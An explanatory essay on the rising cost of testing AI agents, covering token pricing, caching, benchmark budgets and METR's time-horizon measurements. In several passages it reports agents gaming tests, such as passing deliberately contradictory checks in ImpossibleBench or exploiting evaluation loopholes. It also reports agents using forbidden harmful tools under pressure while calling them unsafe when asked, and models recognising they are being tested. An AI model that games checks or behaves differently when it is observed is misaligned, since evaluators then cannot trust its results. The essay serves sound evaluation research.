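# The rising cost of testing AI agents, and whether cheaper predictors can replace direct tests

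## What is a direct behavioral test of an AI agent, and what makes up its cost?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading the results before taking the next step. Companies use agents to write software, do research and operate computers, and developers, governments and outside evaluators test them. Testers usually gave earlier language models a list of questions with known answers and scored one response to each. An agent changes files, runs programs and reacts to the results, so a tester who wants to know how it behaves generally has to let it work and then examine what it did. That takes far more computation than scoring an answer, and often more human labor.

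The tester may want to know what an agent can do, such as repair a faulty program. Or the tester may want to know what the agent does when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats, deceives its users or ignores its instructions when that would be convenient.

### One task, step by step

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects, each with the project's code and its automatic checks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on it. They also followed, round by round, one attempt by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy.

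The attempt begins when the scaffold, the software around the model, sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. In round 1 the model mostly plans. It then requests a tool, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the longer conversation and makes its next request. In round 10 the agent reads an existing test file and writes a small program to reproduce the bug. It writes a debugging script in round 17, runs tests in round 23, runs them again and cleans up its files in round 28, and ends in round 31 with a summary of the repair. A grader, here an ordinary program, then runs the project's checks. The repair counts only if the checks that failed before now pass and the others still do.

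One complete attempt like this is a run (sometimes called a rollout or trial), and the full record of its steps and tool results is the trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also points out that any such test measures the model and the scaffold together. Thirty-one rounds is a short run for a current agent. A long task takes hundreds of steps, or hours to days of work by an agent or a skilled person.

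Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and providers charge by the token. The model retains nothing between rounds, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time. At round 31, it sends the bug report from round 1 again, along with everything since. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means they store the work of processing a passage and charge much less when the same passage is sent again. Even with this discount, Bai and colleagues found that cached text was the largest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work. Across the whole study, agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-turn chat about code.

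### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a disposition, which much of the literature calls a "propensity", is what it tends to do when it has the choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in nearly the same words. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, also separates them. It lists offensive cyber skills and long-range planning among capabilities, and lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems among propensities. It lists the level of human oversight separately, as part of the context in which a model operates.

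The same bug report can test either. In another Astropy task from SWE-bench, the agent must correct an error message so that it names the attribute that is actually missing. Success shows a capability. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the checks in similar tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. The altered Astropy check requires one error message to match two different names. The agents were told to follow the written instructions, leave the checks alone, and stop and explain if a check was wrong. No honest repair can pass the altered checks, so any agent that passes has taken a forbidden shortcut.

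How often agents did so depended heavily on the setting. On a set of short programming problems, stricter wording of the instructions cut the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, although the choice of wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the ordinary versions of the problems. The capability stayed where it was while the behavior changed almost completely. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 54% of cases, and in 9% once it had the option of ending the run and flagging the problem for a human. That option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so a tester cannot measure one situation and apply a standard correction for the others. (Newer models have replaced all of these. The figures matter here for how far they move.)

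Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. A standard model of capability sets the chance of success at

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they use two such curves multiplied together:

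P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A rescales the curve so that its peak is 1. Success is likely only when θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂, which depend on the task. Suppose a system likes red and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the same preference doesn't change the choice. How often a tendency affects behavior therefore depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose, so a tester has to report those stakes along with the rate.

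Pressure changes the stakes in this way. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one for the same job, then sent them increasingly urgent messages about pressures such as deadlines, money and scarce resources. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in about 2% of scenarios. At full pressure, the average across all the models was 46.9%. One series of messages reduced the agent's perceived oversight from review of most of its actions to review of catastrophes only. These rates overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the safe tool always returned an error and the harmful one was the only way to finish. They are still good evidence that a test without pressure can miss a tendency that pressure brings out. A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which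 may change how it behaves.

### The direct test and its price

In a direct test, testers put the agent in the situation of interest, let it act to the end, and judge what it did. Asking the model what it would do is much cheaper but unreliable. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models in PropensityBench about the harmful tools, the models called them unsafe more than 99% of the time, but went on to use those tools under pressure.

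The cost of a set of direct tests is roughly

**tasks × situations per task × repeats × (model tokens × price + computing environment + grading) + the one-time cost of building tasks and timing humans.**

Fixing one bug is weak evidence that an agent can fix another, so testers use dozens or hundreds of tasks. The cost varies widely between tasks. In the SWE-bench study, the task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest, and experts' estimates of difficulty only weakly predicted which tasks would use the most.

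*Situations per task.* A capability test can often use one situation per task, but a test of a disposition usually needs more, for the reasons above. PropensityBench combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests, and a single test can take up to 156 interactions. Most published cost figures come from capability tests, so using them to estimate the cost of a disposition test requires multiplying by the number of situations per task.

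Direct tests often need repeated runs because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times and found that the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. If the behavior of interest is rare, the number of repeats can become the largest factor in a test's cost.

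*Model tokens × price.* Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Take an invented run of 400 rounds in which each round adds 1,500 tokens of tool results and 500 tokens written by the model, and the scaffold never trims the conversation. Leaving aside any charge for storing text in the cache, the bill looks like this:

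| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 600,000 | $8.00 | $4.80 |
| Output | 200,000 | $40.00 | $8.00 |
| Re-reading from the cache | 159,600,000 | $0.20 | $31.92 |
| Total | | | $44.72 |

At the full input price, re-reading alone would cost about $1,277. Because the agent re-reads all the earlier rounds in each new round, doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples this cost.

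Trimming the conversation to save money can raise the cost instead. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra rounds to recover the missing information. The phrasing of the task also affects cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem increased token spending by 29.7%. The scaffold can have a far larger effect than either. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of agent configurations whose costs on identical tasks differed 33-fold.

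The agent needs a computing environment in which it can act without doing damage. For a bug repair, this is a small isolated system that costs little. Tasks in which the agent trains its own models cost more, because one attempt may occupy a graphics processor for 24 hours.

*Grading.* Programs are the cheapest graders and can check facts such as whether code passes its tests. Language models can judge a trajectory against written criteria, but they cost more and are somewhat inconsistent. Human experts are slow and expensive, but testers need them to calibrate the models. The choice of judge can be the main factor in cost. For PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, Hugging Face puts grading at $66 per paper with a small model and about $830 with a larger one.

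Dispositions are harder to grade than repairs because the finished work may not show how the agent did it. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks that an agent could pass only by taking a prohibited shortcut. When they instead had Claude models read the trajectories, the models caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The share of truly bad cases that a method flags is called its sensitivity.

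Building tasks and timing humans are one-time costs for each benchmark. Sehwag and colleagues generated their scenarios with language models and still used 54 reviewers, many with advanced degrees, to check them. Evaluators also pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, partly for comparison and partly to calculate an agent's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, used 71 attempts by experts. Staff time also belongs in this category. The European code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and calls for enough computing budget for long runs and re-runs.

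### A small example, and three ways to spend less

At Fable 5.2 prices, a 250-token question with a 200-token answer costs one cent, so 100 questions cost $1. By comparison, 100 agent tasks run eight times each at $50 per run cost 100 × 8 × $50 = $40,000. Testing each task under six kinds of pressure would raise the total to $240,000, excluding the cost of building the tasks. The $50 covers the hypothetical run above plus about $5 for the environment and grading. It assumes a long task, and many existing benchmark runs cost only a dollar or two.

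Sampling reduces the cost of a direct test by using fewer tasks, fewer repeats, or shorter runs. Running each task once would cost $5,000 instead of $40,000, but the result would be less certain.

Staged evaluation uses cheap tests to decide where to use expensive ones. A tester might run each task once, then run the ten tasks with the most worrying results seven more times each, for $8,500 in all. The first pass is the weak point, because a single run has a seven-in-eight chance of missing a behavior that occurs in one run in eight. The European code includes a version of this approach, in which the results of "lighter-touch" evaluations during development can trigger a fuller assessment.

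Prediction replaces the direct test with a cheap predictor, a much less expensive measurement used to forecast the test's result. It might be a questionnaire, a short task, or a reading of the model's internal activity. The savings could be enormous: if 100 one-cent questions forecast the outcome well enough, $1 of questions could replace $40,000 of direct testing. Finding out whether they do requires validation, which means checking the predictor against the actual outcome, called the criterion, on cases that weren't used to build the predictor. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report an encouraging result, in which dispositions estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks they had held back. But the researchers had induced those dispositions themselves by instructing the models, and the held-back tasks were also questions. Validating a forecast of what an agent does over hundreds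 of steps is much more expensive, because it requires running the direct tests that supply the criterion.

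## How much does testing cost when tasks last hours or days?

Published evaluations of agents have cost anywhere from under a dollar to about $100,000. These figures are hard to compare because one "evaluation" may mean a single model trying each task once, while another may mean seven models trying each task three times. Some researchers also price cached text as if it were new. Nearly all the figures come from capability tests and understate what a test of dispositions would cost.

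### What evaluators have paid

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, runs agents on nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service, and tracks what the runs cost. Its team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or $1.84 per run, according to Hugging Face's April 2026 survey. Each model tried each task only once, and eight tries would bring the total to about $320,000. The extra tries are useful because performance on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight. The HAL team has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

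Costs also vary widely around the average. Running one agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, has cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the scaffold.

PaperBench costs far more per task. One attempt at reproducing each of its 20 machine-learning papers costs about $9,500 in total. Roughly $8,000 of that pays for the agent's model, at $400 per paper, and $1,320 for a small model that grades the results. The 12 hours of graphics-processor time for each paper cost about $18. Because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark, OpenAI, which built it, also made a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200. These figures are for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the cost for a current model would need to be measured again. Processor time is a larger share of the cost on MLE-bench, where agents spend 24 hours on each of 75 machine-learning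 competitions. It makes up about half of the $5,500 total.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or working out from examples how an unknown program behaves. Each model had one attempt of up to three hours at each task, and a program checked its progress every 30 minutes. The estimated cost of running all 77 tasks ranged from $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The average across models was $48.41 per task.

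Tasks that a model never solved accounted for 83% to 99% of its testing cost. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each task it didn't. Unsolved tasks cost more because an agent stops once it solves a task but usually keeps going until time runs out if it is stuck. GPT-6 Astra signaled that it was finished an average of 24 times per failed task, and each time the check failed and the scaffold resumed the run.

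This problem would be worse in tests for bad behavior, at least when the behavior is uncommon. The tester has an answer as soon as an agent misbehaves, but has to let a run finish before counting it as clean. Most of the money would therefore go to long runs in which the agent does nothing wrong.

Repeats and follow-up experiments add to the cost. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, spent about $100,000 on model use alone. They tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours, and ran each task three times. The mean cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those averages, the 756 main runs cost at most about $35,000. The rest presumably went on the study's other experiments, which compared scaffolds and let agents reuse experience from earlier runs. The gap between the strongest and weakest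 models depended on how the repeats were scored. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.237 when scores were averaged, but 0.122 when only each model's best run counted.

Budgets also limit which models get tested. In *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents watch replayed news and markets over several simulated weeks, sleeping most of the time and waking when there is something to do. Every run had a fixed budget, and the researchers left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, when cheaper ones from the same family already used up $20 in one run. Safety testers usually care most about the strongest models, so a rule like this removes the most useful results first. A limited budget also leaves less money for repeated runs, which were badly needed in ReLiveGym because differences between runs of the same agent were the largest source of variation in the scores on every task.

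Dividing each total by the number of runs gives a rough comparison:

| Evaluation | What one run is | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | One attempt at a task from nine benchmarks | $1.84 on average |
| MLE-bench | One competition, 24 hours | about $73 |
| PaperBench | One paper, 12 hours of processor time, with grading | about $475 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One task, up to 3 hours | $3.71 to $397, by model |
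| *Beyond Final Scores* | One task, 2 to 12 hours | $3.90 to $89.90, by model |

A test's time limit is a poor predictor of its cost. Hunyuan hy4 and GPT-6 Astra had the same three-hour limit, but running one cost about 107 times as much as running the other.

### Why cost can grow faster than length

The number of steps matters more than the number of hours, because of the re-reading at every step. Suppose each step adds *d* tokens and the scaffold keeps everything. At step *k* the model reads *kd* tokens, so over *n* steps it reads

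*d*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *d* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If *d* is 2,000, an agent reads about 10 million tokens in a run of 100 steps and about 1 billion in a run of 1,000 steps. Making the run ten times as long means the agent reads 99 times as many tokens.

Caching and a cap on the history change this in different ways. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, with 90% off for text read from the cache and a 25% surcharge for storing text there, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Leaving out what the model writes, those prices give:

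| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | $101 | $10,010 | 99 times |
| Full history, with caching | $12 | $1,024 | 83 times |
| History capped at 60,000 tokens, no caching | $51 | $591 | 12 times |

Even with caching, the amount of re-reading still grows with the square of the run's length. If the conversation is capped at 60,000 tokens, every step after it reaches the cap costs the same, so the total cost then rises roughly in line with the number of steps. Caching saves more than the cap on the short run but less on the long one.

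A tester generally can't get both savings in full, because caches usually work from the start of a conversation onward. When the scaffold drops the oldest text, the provider has to process much of the remainder again. Very long runs need some kind of cap anyway. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 1 million tokens at once, and at 2,000 tokens per step the conversation would reach that limit at step 500. After that, the total number of tokens processed would grow linearly, which would lower the 1,000-step total to about 750 million.

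The cap changes what the test measures. ReLiveGym used this same limit of 60,000 tokens and discarded the oldest history except the original instruction. An agent without its early history may repeat old mistakes. In a test of dispositions, it may also have lost a warning or a promise from the start of the run, so the tester can't tell whether it disregarded the warning or no longer had it.

Real spending follows the formula fairly closely. If agents work at a steady pace and keep their whole history, three equal stretches of a run should cost in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5, or 11%, 33% and 56% of the total. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three hours accounted for 18%, 31% and 51% of spending. The first hour's share is probably higher than predicted because agents that solve a task early drop out. But 58% of solutions came in the first hour. Total spending per solution was about $708 in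 the third hour, compared with $90 in the first.

These dollar amounts need correcting because Li and colleagues applied no discount for caching. GPT-6 Astra's average run used 39.4 million tokens over about 214 calls to the model, and nearly all of its $397 cost was for input priced at the full rate. If the run's history grew evenly and the provider charged the cached rate whenever the model re-read it, the same run would cost a little under $50, and all 77 tasks less than $4,000. This rough estimate assumes perfect caching, but the $30,581 total could still easily be several times what a careful tester would pay.

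Cost estimates also depend on the price list used. Li and colleagues estimate $67.60 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used 33.5 million tokens. Artificial Analysis listed the model's price in September as $4 per million input tokens, and at that rate those tokens would cost about $134. The sixfold gap between the two OpenAI models may therefore be partly due to the choice of price list.

Even after the correction, one long task costs nearly 30 times as much as the average task in the Intelligence Index, a set of nine evaluations that mixes question sets with some agent tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of the whole index at $3,013.30 for that model, with a weighted average of $1.67 per task.

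### Scores depend on the spending limit

Testers can save money by setting a lower cap on each run, but the cap affects the result. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, showed the size of this effect with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started six models from a record set in March 2026 and gave each model one run of up to $10,000 over five days, with access to 32 high-end graphics processors.

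GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any price. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending bought roughly the same further gain. The gains were small, about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, but a test with a low limit would have missed much of the difference between the older and newer models. (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out the models released just after those, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.)

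In these runs the experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost, because the agents could use the processors continuously and ran many trials. Cheaper tokens would therefore have saved little. METR thinks its scaffold used the processors wastefully. Checking the results took further computation. Training times vary by chance, so when a solution seemed to make progress, METR re-ran it at least 40 times, and some of the apparent progress disappeared.

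METR also calculated the budget at which a human would have made as much progress as the agent for the same money, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. These figures rely on an estimate that people need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. If they needed only $1,000, the figure for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The record of what each agent achieved at each level of spending is much more reliable than the comparison with people.

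In a separate note on metrics, METR treats an agent's score as a function of what the tester spends. If the curve flattens early, a score at any reasonable budget describes the agent well enough, but if it is still rising, a single score reflects the budget as well as the agent's ability, so testers should report the curve. METR adds that one long run may not give the whole curve. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so its progress after one day may not match the result of a one-day test.

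Testers sometimes limit the tokens a model can use for reasons that have little to do with its ability. METR's note quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for it to calculate time horizons. The cap is a sensible way to keep telling models apart, but the scores understate what the models can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

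Larger token limits also tend to mean fewer runs, which makes the estimates least reliable at the budgets where models perform best. On an earlier simulated network attack, AISI averaged results over 15 runs for several models up to 10 million tokens, but over only 5 runs up to 100 million.

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggests that cutting the time limit from three hours to one would have moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth, partly because the model takes a long time over each step. GPT-6 Astra would have kept 34 of its 36 solutions, which it found within the first hour.

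A more expensive setup is not necessarily better. Hugging Face describes one combination of model and scaffold that cost $1,577 and scored 40% on a benchmark of web tasks, and another that cost $171 and scored 42%. A spending curve is informative when it follows one agent as its budget rises, but when it compares different agents, high spending may only reflect a wasteful scaffold.

When testing dispositions, the limit determines which situations the agent reaches. An agent that cheats only after several honest attempts have failed will appear honest in a short run. Published studies don't report how often this happens, but some capability tests have incidentally found agents taking shortcuts. *Beyond Final Scores* examined the best solution from each pairing of model and task and found that 16 of 252 exploited loopholes in the evaluation. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16. In METR's runs,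 some agents used tricks such as stopping training the moment they met the target. A tester who ends unsuccessful runs early to save money may cut off the part where such behavior would appear.

### Are agents getting more expensive?

Analysts who have worked from METR's test data disagree about whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people whose work they do.

The argument that agents' hourly costs are rising starts from a chart that METR published with its results for GPT-5 in 2025. The chart plots each model's time horizon against the money it may spend on a task, and dividing the money by the time horizon gives a rough hourly rate. At the cheapest point on each curve, the rate is about 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the top of its curve, where more spending adds little to the time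 horizon, o3 costs about $350 an hour. Models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly rates at both points. If that pattern holds, part of the growth in time horizons comes from heavier spending, and hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. The newest agents might then be too expensive to use for some of the jobs they can do.

The objection is that dividing a spending limit by a time horizon doesn't give the price of any actual task. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes with tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to cover those tasks even if typical ones cost far less. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the chart-based method needs a limit of more than $10 to produce a time horizon in that range.

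By contrast, when recent models succeed at tasks near their time horizon, an individual run costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't risen from older models to newer ones. Time horizons doubled about every three months even with spending held to 1/32 of the human cost.

The objection is right about method, because it is based on the cost of the runs themselves, while the chart's prices for o3 and GPT-5 were based on figures from o1, a particularly expensive model. But the run-by-run analysis also has weaknesses. It estimates prices from total token counts by assuming that half the tokens are input and half output, and its 3% figure covers only successful runs. Including failed runs raises the ratio for several reasoning models, though the ratio still shows no upward trend.

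An evaluator's budget, however, depends on the dollar cost of each run. If agents always cost 3% of human labor, the cost of a successful run at the frontier grows in proportion to the length of the tasks they can do. If human labor costs $150 an hour, a run would cost $36 for an 8-hour task and $720 for a 160-hour task. Evaluators also pay for failed runs, and about half of runs fail at the 50% time horizon. So if the more optimistic side of this dispute is right, companies can save money by automating work, but testing agents on the longest tasks will still get more expensive as those tasks lengthen.

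METR's note cites research finding that any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, while frontier performance keeps getting more expensive. A given benchmark therefore gets cheaper to run each year, but the strongest new models may solve nearly all of it, and testers then learn little from running it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is the best recent evidence that a demanding test can be cheap. The agent has to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, without human help. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 attempts and says the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. All 12 attempts together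 would have cost about $2,000.

Hours of work by a leading model can evidently cost little, but the conditions of this test favored a low figure. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agent extra access at the start, all of which may have shortened the runs. The median also comes from a model that succeeded every time, and failed runs tend to cost more. It isn't comparable to the $664 average cost of GPT-6 Astra's unsolved tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, because that figure has no discount for caching and covers many different tasks.

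Twelve runs were enough because the question was whether the model could do it, and the model did it every time. A tester who wanted to know whether an agent would attack a network it had been told to leave alone might need hundreds of runs in several versions of the situation. At $168 each, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000. The $168 also doesn't include the work of designing and securing the network, which AISI did in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Cheaper computing would do little to reduce that work.

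## Which costs remain even if computing gets cheaper?

In theory, METR can measure an agent's time horizon with about one day of computing. The whole job takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, not counting the years spent building the tasks and timing people on them. Cheaper computing would barely reduce the cost of this other work.

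### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score it. METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes 4 hours and another 9, the length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

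The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets the steepness and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half. Take an invented agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

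Actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same tasks is therefore a poor substitute for adding new ones, which people have to build.

### The work around the runs

Before the main runs, METR's staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they also have to arrange access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For an open model, they need a provider that runs it correctly and, because some tasks are private, keeps no data. They then try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

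METR then does about 1,000 runs. It has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, which happens often, or when a task turns out to be faulty. Other testers have this problem too, and Hugging Face cites errors in the computing environment in roughly 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks in HAL, the leaderboard whose costs appear above. Faulty tasks can also inflate a model's score. On the original airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38%.

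After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide the scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes better automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, so this stage may get quicker. In a test of dispositions, though, the review is itself the measurement, because the test is meant to find out whether the agent behaved badly. It would be hard to leave that judgment to a model until people had checked its judgments on many similar runs.

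### Running out of hard tasks

In 2026, METR's method produced a very imprecise estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported the estimate as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

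The suite has 228 tasks, but more than a third of them take people under four minutes. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those, which is almost no help in determining whether its time horizon is 10 hours or 50. There are far fewer very long tasks, and METR has more often guessed than measured how long they take people, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the time horizon estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

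The estimates also became more sensitive to modeling mistakes. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. On May 8, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Another thousand runs on those tasks would not have made the measurements much more reliable.

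The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, not counting payment for failed attempts. The agent's successful runs might cost only about 3% as much as the human labor, as in the analysis described earlier.

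Recruiting people to do the tasks may be harder than paying them. A 160-hour task is four weeks of full-time work, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take one on, since some would have to quit their jobs. The human timings for METR's two main sources of tasks have taken several researcher-years and are still incomplete.

A test suite may be too easy by the time it is ready. METR and Epoch AI, a research organization, built a set of long coding tasks called MirrorCode, in which agents reimplement existing software. Models seem to have partly saturated it during development, which means they solved so much of it that it was becoming less useful for telling strong models apart. The tasks were also less representative than METR wanted. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so anyone who spends half a year building a suite has to design it for models they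 haven't seen.

A new suite also requires rerunning old models, because otherwise there is no trend to compare with. When METR expanded its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

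### How precise do the human times need to be?

If rough timings were good enough, evaluators could save much of this money. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

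Another problem is that METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. Taking the failures into account raised time horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it hires know less about the task than a professional would know about their own work. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

So rough timings are enough for an evaluator who only wants the trend, but not for one who has to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed limit. Even the trend's doubling time could be wrong if METR tended to assign stronger people to harder tasks, and checking this requires data that METR hasn't published.

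Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI, and hiring more human testers or paying them better wouldn't fix that. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

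### Could AI build the tests?

In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the earlier suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. By that account, the length of tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months on the original plot, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

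According to Newsroom America, it has become hard to measure work that has no clear standard of success or whose results take a long time to judge, such as deciding what to research next. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Much AI research is work of this kind, and adding longer coding tasks won't make it easier to measure.

Designing an evaluation is one of these tasks, and METR tested models on it by having them propose new evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two statements seem to conflict, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being something its researchers would use. Models are improving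 at this task, but there is little sign yet that they save METR much work.

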